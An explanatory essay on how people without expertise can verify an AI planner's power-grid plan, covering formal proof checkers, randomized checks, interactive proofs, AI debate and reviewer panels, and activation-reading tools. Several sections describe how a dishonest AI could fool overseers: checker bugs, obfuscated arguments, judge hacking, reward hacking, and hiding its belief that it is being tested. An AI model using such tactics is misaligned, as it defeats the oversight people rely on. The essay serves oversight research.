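The proof must be in a formal language in which every step applies a fixed rule. One rule allows the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A then B". If a proof about the grid software contains "line 12 is under repair" and "if line 12 is under repair, its breaker is locked", the next line can be "the breaker on line 12 is locked". The checker only compares patterns of symbols, so the person running it doesn't need to know what a breaker is. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that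 a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People rarely write out that many steps by hand, but AI systems now write proofs in this detail.

### Proofs that almost nobody has followed

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its AI model Claude, that settles the *invariant subspace problem*. The problem is about transformations, which are rules for moving the points of a space. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional space called a Hilbert space leaves some smaller part of the space unchanged in this way, and Claude constructed a transformation that doesn't.

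Experts have been wrong about the invariant subspace problem before. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer to Claude's in 2013. A gap came to light within days, and they withdrew it. Claude's paper came with a version in Lean, a proof checker. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and a reader who can't follow it can still check it by running Lean.

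Claude also helped the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true."

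People can also get such proofs in fields they don't know. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formally prove a relative's theorem in financial mathematics, a subject Traytel admits to being "quite clueless" about. Three weeks later Claude had finished a proof of more than 100,000 lines, which the proof checker Isabelle accepted. Traytel is an expert on Isabelle, so the grid operators would still need someone who knows the checker.

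### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

Philosophers argued about this kind of knowledge long before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove a century earlier. They reduced it to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and computers spent more than 1,000 hours checking them, which no person could do by hand.

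In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians can survey an ordinary proof, meaning that they can go through it and see for themselves that it is right, but that they had to trust a computer for the four-colour theorem. He concluded that they knew the theorem partly by experiment, as physicists know things. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius named Simon. Simon publishes proofs at first, but later he only announces results whose proofs are too long to write down, and the Martians accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer had the same form, although people have much better evidence that computers are reliable.

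Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being able to survey a proof helps people check whether it is correct, but isn't what makes it a proof. Others pointed out that mathematicians had always trusted long hand calculations, which can also contain errors. A student who later examined part of Appel and Haken's hand-checked argument found an error, which Appel and Haken repaired.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-color theorem. Readers of the 1976 proof had to trust a program written for that one problem, while readers of Gonthier's could rely on a general-purpose checker that many people had used for other proofs. Tymoczko was right that this is still trust based on experience. But the grid operators would be much better off than the Martians, because their evidence that the checker is reliable doesn't come from the planner.

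The checker can still be wrong. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) reports a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof because of a bug, and so did a second checker, Nanoda. A planner that searched for such bugs could get both checkers to accept a false claim.

de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes the response. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has its own formal proof that it is consistent, and users can run them all with one command. Several of these checkers accepted the Riemann proof, including independent ones in different programming languages. Operators should ask for the same, though several checkers could share a mistake, as Lean and Nanoda did.

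### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is what they meant. Buzzard gives an example on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

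That mistake would be noticed quickly, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more worrying. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code was a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the checker had accepted the code could easily have assumed it did.

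Suppose the grid planner proves that, whenever all sensors agree exactly, the software never closes a breaker on a line under repair. Real sensors almost never agree exactly, so the proof could be valid and still almost never apply. The operators could discover this without knowing control theory by asking for ten moments in last year's records when all the proof's assumptions held.

They could also change the statement to something false and see whether the checker still accepts the proof. The little-known website Go Check Yourself tried this with Claude's theorem in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The theorem applies only to subspaces that are "closed" in a technical sense, and it is false without that condition. When the website removed the condition, the checker rejected the proof. The website also traced the formal statement back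 to its definitions and confirmed that it matched the original problem.

Some statements are much harder to check. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of algebraic objects, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because experts had vetted its formal version before Alpöge released the proof. Two programs then confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement. The operators could similarly work with a control theorist to agree on the statements before the planner starts on the proofs. She would have to read only the statements and their definitions, which may be far shorter than the proofs. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz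 and Taylor advise mathematicians who use AI to write formal proofs to learn to read the statements themselves.

A plan for a physical system also needs a link between the mathematics and the world. In *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026), an AI system translated 505 of the 509 in-scope items in a quantum mechanics textbook into Lean and corrected 24 errors in the book. It kept the physical postulates separate from the mathematics.

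The same separation would help with the grid's stability proof. A checker would accept the proof even though the planner wrongly assumed that measurements never arrive more than 200 milliseconds late, because the conclusion follows from that assumption. But the formal statement would include the 200-millisecond limit, so an operator could check it by measuring the delay at Hillcrest, without reading the proof.

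### Questioning a prover that may lie

Checking a formal proof can take a lot of computing. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude formalized a proof of the theorem in about eleven days. When Buzzard tried to check the proof's 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a much larger one. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed a theory of how someone with little computing power can check a claim by asking unpredictable questions.

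In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. The method needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover will almost always convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover, however clever or dishonest, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier.

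A colour-blind operator can use an AI planner's answers to check whether two otherwise identical cables differ in colour. She shows the planner both cables, holds them behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. She brings them out and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the planner can always tell. If they don't, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The test works even though the operator can't see the colours, and even if the planner knows the whole procedure, as long as it can't see the coin.

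Interactive proofs can help even when a claim, such as that no three-weekend schedule exists for the substations, has no known short proof. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed in 1990 that a prover can establish such claims by answering a series of random mathematical questions. The verifier's work stays manageable, but the prover may need far more computing power than any real system has.

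Rūsiņš Freivalds had already found a more practical check in 1977. Suppose the planner multiplies two square tables of numbers, or *matrices*, A and B, to predict how power will flow after a fault, and reports the answer C. The operators can check C as follows:

1. Choose a random list r of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each column.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two answers.

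For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the planner's product, C, has 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), multiplying B by r gives (6, 8), and multiplying A by that gives (22, 50). Multiplying C by r gives (22, 51), so the check catches the error. If r were (1, 0), the check would miss it, because the column containing the mistake would be multiplied by 0. Two of the four possible lists, (0, 1) and (1, 1), catch the error.

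The same reasoning works for tables of any size. If an entry of C is wrong, and two lists differ only in the position for that entry's column, at least one will reveal the error, because changing that position changes the mismatch in the entry's row. A wrong answer therefore passes a random check at most half the time, and passes 20 independent checks less than one time in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, each check takes about 3 million multiplications, while repeating the whole calculation the standard way takes a billion.

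### Spot checks on 1,000 requirements

Most of the grid's 1,000 requirements can't be tested so neatly, but operators can still test a random sample. If 50 of the requirements are broken, each random check has a 95 percent chance of missing them all. The chance that 59 checks all miss is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 percent, so the operators have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault. In two weeks, one operator could spend about 80 minutes on each check.

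A sound plan always passes all 59 checks, while a plan with 50 broken requirements passes them all about one time in 20. A full pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 and raises the operators' odds that the plan is sound from 4:1 to about 80:1, provided that broken plans usually have at least 50 broken requirements.

A plan with only one broken requirement is much harder to catch. If the operators check 100 requirements, they have only a 10 percent chance of picking the broken one. If they find nothing, the odds that the plan has no fault rise from 4 to 1 to just 4.4 to 1. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the fault, they would have to check 950 requirements. This is a serious weakness because a single broken requirement can cause a blackout.

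The planner also mustn't be able to predict which requirements the operators will pick, so the operators should draw the numbers themselves after the planner has submitted its final version. The calculation would no longer hold if the planner suggested the 59 requirements or could edit the plan after seeing the list.

### Making one fault show up everywhere

Freivalds' check can find a single wrong number in a table of a million because each row of the comparison combines many entries. *Probabilistically checkable proofs* extend this idea to whole proofs by rewriting them so that any error appears in many places.

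Suppose a plan has two requirements, and a computer records 0 for one that holds and 1 for one that is broken. It plots the two results at positions 1 and 2, draws a straight line through them, and reads off the line's height at positions 3, 4, 5 and so on. If both requirements hold, every height is 0. If only the second is broken, the heights from position 1 are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so a single fault changes every height except the first.

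With 1,000 requirements, the computer would use a polynomial, a curve whose formula here has powers of x up to 999. Such a curve can equal zero at no more than 999 positions unless it is zero everywhere. If the computer extends the list to a million positions, a single broken requirement makes at least 999,001 entries nonzero. Checking one random entry would find the problem 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for checking one of the original requirements at random.

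A dishonest planner could fill the list with zeros. To catch this, the method must also encode the calculations that decide whether each requirement holds, and check randomly chosen entries for consistency with each other and with the claim. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund and colleagues proved that this is possible for every claim in NP. The verifier reads only a fixed number of entries, however long the proof is, and rejects a false claim at least half the time.

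A claim can be verified this way only if it is formal, meaning that a calculation can decide whether it is true. "The simulator kept supply and demand matched on last January's records" can meet that condition, because it concerns what a known program does with known data. Cryptographers use related methods to produce short proofs that a program ran correctly, so a planner couldn't easily invent a simulation it never ran. It could still run ten simulations and give the operators a proof of only the successful one. Nor can a proof reveal an unrecorded fault in a rusty breaker, because the planner's calculations contain only what somebody has measured or assumed about the breaker.

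### When the verifier makes mistakes

The theory of interactive proofs assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the theory to people, who misread numbers and get tired. In its protocol, the claim stays fixed while a person chooses checks and an AI system supplies the details for each one. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if the allowed rounds run out before there is enough evidence.

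Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. Then

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

Freivalds' check, done correctly, passes a false claim with a probability of at most one half. If the operators do it correctly at least 98 percent of the time, that probability rises to at most 51 percent. They start with an evidence score of 1 and divide it by 0.51 after each pass. If they are willing to approve 5 percent of false claims, they approve a claim when its score reaches 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. The score is 14.8 after four passes and 29 after five, so they need five passes.

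Zhang and colleagues proved that this rule keeps false acceptance within the chosen limit even if the planner adapts each answer to the earlier questions. The operators can also follow up on anything suspicious, as long as they ask random questions often enough and count only the evidence those questions guarantee.

More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but give the operators more chances to reject a true one by mistake. The figures below are for a planner that always supplies what a check needs.

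| Checks that must all pass | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 20 | less than 0.001% | 33% |

If the operators want to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and reject at most 10 percent of true ones, five is the only number of checks that guarantees both. If they were right only 90 percent of the time, no number of checks would guarantee both.

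Several small checks can be safer than one big one. In an example with 20-by-20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues compared doing the full multiplication once with doing five Freivalds checks. The chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most 6.2 percent for the full multiplication, because the person might make a mistake, and at most 3.3 percent for the five checks. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is. Halving the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication lowered its limit to 3.4 percent.

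The protocol works badly for long lists in which one item may be wrong. If a conference schedule has 100 requirements and a person judges each requirement correctly 90 percent of the time, the protocol needs 332 random checks to keep the chance of accepting a flawed schedule below 5 percent, so checking all 100 would be simpler.

The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If the planner keeps submitting new flawed plans, each with a 5 percent chance of acceptance, it has about an even chance of getting at least one accepted within 14 attempts.

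Zhang and colleagues tested the protocol on pairs of AI models, in which one defended its answers to difficult questions and the other could challenge them. Nobody has yet tested it with people. On a set of science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without revision 67 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. On a harder set, it accepted 25 percent of the right answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was slight evidence that an answer was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the harder questions, with a ratio of about 2.

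In two further tests, the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 6 percent of them in one test and 9 percent in the other. But these models didn't use the prescribed checks or the evidence score, and the verifier could accept an answer without asking anything. The tests measured how well AI models judge such conversations, so they don't show whether the protocol works for people.

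### Judging an argument one step at a time

The closest test with people is *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), in which Saunders and colleagues split arguments into steps and showed each judge only one. If this worked, many operators could together check an argument that none of them could follow as a whole. By Zhang and colleagues' account, the method caught some invalid arguments, but people's judgements of the same step varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

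Small errors add up in such a system. If judges correctly pass a sound step 90 percent of the time and an argument has ten sound steps, all ten will pass only 35 percent of the time. The company could ask three people about each step and take the majority view. If their mistakes are independent, each sound step then passes 97 percent of the time and the whole argument 75 percent of the time. But their mistakes may not be independent, because a badly written step could confuse all three.

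An argument can also be wrong when every step looks right, because a word can change meaning between steps. One operator might approve a proof that the grid is "stable" in the technical sense, and another might approve the step "the grid is stable, so the power will stay on" because it is true in the everyday sense. A formal proof avoids this problem because a defined term means the same thing on every line.

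### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train AI systems to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model to solve school arithmetic problems and a smaller one to judge its solutions. Sometimes they rewarded the large model for correct solutions that the small one accepted, and sometimes for wrong solutions that fooled it. They then retrained the small model on both kinds. As training went on, people given little time became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at catching the deceptive ones.

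The model trained to produce checkable solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, though its solutions were easier for people to check. The models and problems were very simple by today's standards, so we can't infer much about how much accuracy a grid planner would lose from similar training.

The small model in that experiment had learned what a good solution looks like, and a cleverer system might still fool it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues avoided this risk in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) by training a model to satisfy a fixed verifier with a mathematical guarantee. Their model found the largest number that divides two others. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the model could give the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6 as evidence. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, and therefore 6, so no larger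 number can divide both. A person can confirm this in seconds, and no equation could make a wrong answer pass, however the model was trained. Zhang and colleagues point out that only this protection against wrong answers is guaranteed, and that how often the model proves a right answer depends on how well it has learned.

### What these checks reach in the grid plan

In the grid plan, a proof checker is most useful for the code. It could confirm, for example, that the software never closes a breaker on a line marked as under repair. The operators would also need to know that the proof applies to the code they install, and that repair crews always mark the line.

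A proof checker could limit the harm from the planner's unnamed groups of grid states. The operators could require a proof that the software never disconnects a line whose backup is out of service, whichever group it assigns the grid's current state to. The proof would guard against that failure even though the operators still wouldn't know what the groups mean or whether the planner had chosen them well. If the planner can't prove this, the operators can ask for software that refuses any command to disconnect such a line.

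Random tests work better for equipment. The operators can pick breakers themselves and time them, which would probably reveal a fault shared by one breaker in 20 but could easily miss a single bad one. They should test every one of the few breakers whose failure could black out a region.

None of these methods can supply a requirement that nobody wrote down. Even if the software passes every proof and the equipment passes every test, the company could still switch over in January, when snow closes the road to Hillcrest and the repair crew can't get through.

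## Does it help to have another AI examine the plan?

A second AI system might catch the problem with January. In a few hours it could read the whole plan and the company's maintenance logs, and connect the assumption about repair crews with the winter closures of the road to Hillcrest. The operators wouldn't have to take its word for this, because they could read the page and the logs themselves.

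A *reviewer*, a second AI system asked to find reasons to reject the plan, also has no incentive to leave out bad news. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. However, the AI systems also reported flaws that weren't there. In the 2022 work, larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

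If the reviewer reports 30 faults in the grid plan and the planner disputes all of them, the operators need a way to decide between two experts whose reasoning they can't follow.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one in their 2018 paper "AI safety via debate". Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Each round narrows the disagreement to one part of the previous claim, until the judge can settle it unaided. A debate about the grid plan might go like this:

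1. The planner claims that the power will stay on if the main control computer fails during the switchover.
2. The reviewer replies that the backup computer at Hillcrest starts too slowly.
3. The planner cites a page that gives a starting time of two seconds, which is fast enough.
4. The reviewer answers that the figure is for a newer model than the one at Hillcrest.
5. An operator phones Hillcrest and asks someone to read out the label on the machine.

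Whoever is right about the label wins the whole debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an argument about a large change to a program depends on which version of a software library is installed.

A false claim must depend on at least one false part, so an honest opponent can keep picking the false part until the judge can see the mistake. If each claim splits into two, ten times over, the judge has to check only one of the 1,024 final claims. The 2018 paper proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power could settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class goes far beyond NP. However, the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing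 power.

Debate is mainly a proposal for training AI systems. Developers would reward whichever system won, hoping that honest arguments would win more often. Operators who hold one debate about a finished plan get help only with that decision.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Operators who question only the planner are in the same position as this judge. In most experiments the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a confident case is no evidence that the answer is right.

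### Debates with people as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgements from people on ten scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, saw an AI system's arguments, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, one copy defended one of the two statements.

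| What happened between the two answers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

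The gains from debate alone and from the two kinds of voting were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes by grouping the answers of people in the debate and discussion conditions, not by running separate experiments. People who talked the debate over with others were right 63.0 percent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it, so the discussion itself did not improve their accuracy. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

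The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group started below 50 percent, so its accuracy would have risen even if everyone had guessed again. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 53 were right after the debate, and guessing would produce at least that many right answers about one time in eleven. The nine-point lead over consultancy at the end could also be chance. But when the researchers pooled this group with the people who later discussed their debates, 61.3 percent were right after reading a debate. The pooled group was more than twice as large, so guessing is a poor explanation for that result.

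If judges are right 57.6 percent of the time and equally likely to err in either direction, their verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. A verdict in the plan's favor would then raise the grid operators' odds that it is sound from 4:1 to 5.4:1. A weighted vote, with a ratio of about 1.9, would raise them to 7.5:1. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate, a little over a quarter of the pool, were right 75 percent of the time, which gives a ratio of 3, the same as for the weekend trial at one substation.

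The topics were unfamiliar but simple, and no question required a long chain of reasoning. A typical question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. The grid plan is much harder to judge. Also, no outside expert had verified the statements.

Earlier experiments hid information from the judge. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes how his team hired half of New York University's debate team in 2023 to argue about short stories the judges hadn't read. The debaters could show the judges verified quotations, and the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 Khan and colleagues got the same result with AI debaters, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. But when Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let weak AI judges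 see everything the debaters saw, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer directly.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. The grid operators are partly in that position, since they can open any page of the plan but can't read them all. A reviewer that points them to the right page would give them information they lack, but they may be no better off if the page is control theory they can't follow.

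### One good critique

A power company with many plans to review might also have an AI system judge them. Carro and colleagues tested this with several models weaker than the debaters, with mixed results. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3, a very small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

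Elasky and colleagues tried to find when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was right. Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models they tried. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as with consultancy.

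In the three successful pairs, the reviewing model was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the reviewer's objections instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairs, the reviewer was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking after receiving the review. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible for people too, since operators gain little from an objection if they treat it as one more expert opinion.

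Most of the benefit came from the reviewer's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. At least for faults that a test can confirm, the grid operators may therefore get most of the benefit of a debate by asking for one written critique and spending their time checking it.

### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, and prevented several kinds of cheating. For example, a debater could say that the grid is "stable" and decide later whether that meant the technical or the everyday sense. Their remedy was to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question the copy. The copy has no information about the rest of the debate, so it can't pick the more convenient meaning.

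*Debate update* (2020) reported an unsolved problem called *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Its simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to call it prime picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factors below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one was false could use that skill to find the factors, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

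An AI planner might argue that a power grid can survive any single fault by splitting the claim in two, then splitting each part again, until ten rounds have produced 1,024 small steps, one of which is wrong. A reviewing AI that has studied thousands of other grids might correctly predict that this one will fail but be unable to find the wrong step. It could only tell the operators that each step has about one chance in a thousand of being the wrong one. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through this particular trick, but the misleading arguments about physics problems in their experiments were harder to spot.

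If one in 1,024 steps of an argument is wrong, a step that the operators check at random will be correct 1,023 times out of 1,024. In a sound argument, it would be correct every time. Finding a correct step is therefore very weak evidence that the argument is sound, with a likelihood ratio of 1.001. A dishonest reviewer could also insist that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere, and the operators would be unable to distinguish this from an honest reviewer's criticism of a flawed one.

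The planner doesn't have to know where the error in its plan is. Barnes and Christiano describe a method in which a debater keeps adding claims that are probably true if its answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, then after enough of these claims at least one is almost certainly false, and the debater can honestly say it doesn't know which.

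Irving has written that later experiments on overseeing AI systems were too underpowered to detect this problem. It had little chance to arise in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, which consisted of three short turns on a factual question, but it could easily arise with a 600-page plan.

### Making the planner point to the mistake

*Prover-estimator debate*, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, shifts the job of finding errors from the reviewer to the planner. The planner, called the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The reviewer, called the *estimator*, only gives the probability that each one is true. The planner must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a mistake, the reviewer wins.

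In the example with 1,024 steps, the reviewer could give each step a probability of 99.9 percent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 36 percent, so the argument fails unless the planner can show that some probability is too low. The planner can't reliably show this, because it doesn't know which step is wrong either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest reviewer can win on average against a dishonest planner without much more computing power than the planner.

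The drawback is that the reviewer could give the same probabilities to a sound argument with 1,024 steps. A sound argument can win only if it is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose the grid has four independent safeguards against a blackout, any one of which is enough. If each works 90 percent of the time, at least one will work 99.99 percent of the time. If the reviewer lowers each figure to 80 percent, the chance is still 99.84 percent, so this argument is stable, unlike the chain of 1,024 steps.

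The planner must also have the correct answers to the smaller claims it relies on. If it can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its plan even when the plan is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the safe side. It could still be expensive for a power company that keeps running its old software, because that software will eventually fail.

The first version of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. A corrected version appeared in July 2026. In the comments on the paper, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Nobody knows how many of the arguments that engineers rely on are stable. The theorem also applies to players who have found their best strategies, and training may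 not get real AI systems that far. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote, has to assume, among other things, that there are no obfuscated arguments and that the people involved have good judgement.

### Mistakes that a debater can exploit

Judges make mistakes too, and predictable ones are the most dangerous. Suppose the operator judging a debate is right about 95 percent of random claims but always believes figures from simulations. A debater that has learned this can steer every debate towards a simulated figure. The operator will then misjudge the deciding claim far more than 5 percent of the time.

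Researchers call exploiting a judge's weaknesses *judge hacking*. AI judges are known to prefer longer answers, answers in a particular position and text that they wrote themselves. Carro and colleagues had both debaters speak at the same time because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. They also mention two training experiments from 2026. In one, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, and the models improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate did less *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the task properly, than models trained by a standard method. Debate may therefore make judges harder to exploit, but models can still learn to exploit them.

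A jury could help if its members have different weaknesses, which may be part of why voting did well among people. Carro and colleagues formed juries from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that the copies shared errors. After a discussion, a judge who alone had the right answer dropped it 26 percent of the time, while one who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18 percent of the time. In juries of different models, these figures were 19 and 26 percent, respectively. Juries of seven copies gained nothing from discussion, but the accuracy of juries of seven drawn from different models rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The mixed juries also had different invented personalities, so the gain may not have come from using different models.

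### Reviewers with the same blind spot

The operators could ask several AI systems to review the plan and approve it only if none of them found a serious fault. This helps less if the reviewers miss the same faults. Two copies of one model probably will, and two models from different companies might too if both learned about power grids from textbooks that barely cover ice storms.

Suppose each reviewer approves every sound plan and misses the flaw in 20 out of 100 flawed plans. One reviewer's approval then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the operators' odds that the plan is sound from 4:1 to 20:1. If a second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, both will miss the flaw in only 4 out of 100 flawed plans, so approval from both raises the odds to 100:1.

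Now suppose that neither reviewer can see the flaw in 10 of the 100 flawed plans. Of the other 90 flaws, each reviewer misses 10, independently of the other. Each misses 20 in total, as before, but both now miss the flaw in about 11 plans. Two approvals therefore raise the odds to only 36 to 1.

| Reviewers who all approve | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
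| 1 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 36 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 3 | 500 to 1 | 39.5 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

With the shared blind spot, the odds cannot rise above 40 to 1, even with a thousand reviewers. Operators who assumed that three reviewers were independent would think they had a 1 in 501 chance of approving a flawed plan, when the true chance was about 1 in 40.

The company could estimate how often the two reviewers miss the same flaws by giving both of them 100 old plans, each with a known flaw. If each reviewer missed 20 flaws and their errors were independent, they would have about four misses in common, so eleven would be a warning that they tend to make the same mistakes. This test can't cover flaws that people have never noticed, and every AI system may miss those too.

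What a reviewer reads matters as much as who built it. A reviewer that sees only the planner's stability proof will accept the proof's mistaken 200-millisecond limit, even if a different company built the reviewer. A copy of the planner that rereads the manual and starts from the raw measurements might notice the longer delays at Hillcrest. The operators should therefore give reviewers the original documents and ask for their findings before showing them the planner's explanation.

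### Translating the planner's internal state

Another approach is to look inside the planner. A language model computes *activations* as it works, which are long lists of numbers that represent its internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool at Anthropic that turns these numbers into English. One copy of the model describes an activation, and a second copy tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Developers train both copies together to make the recovered numbers match the originals.

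Such a tool might reveal something the planner had left out of its answers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. They then checked these findings by other methods. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Translating the differences between these models and the originals revealed the word for most of them.

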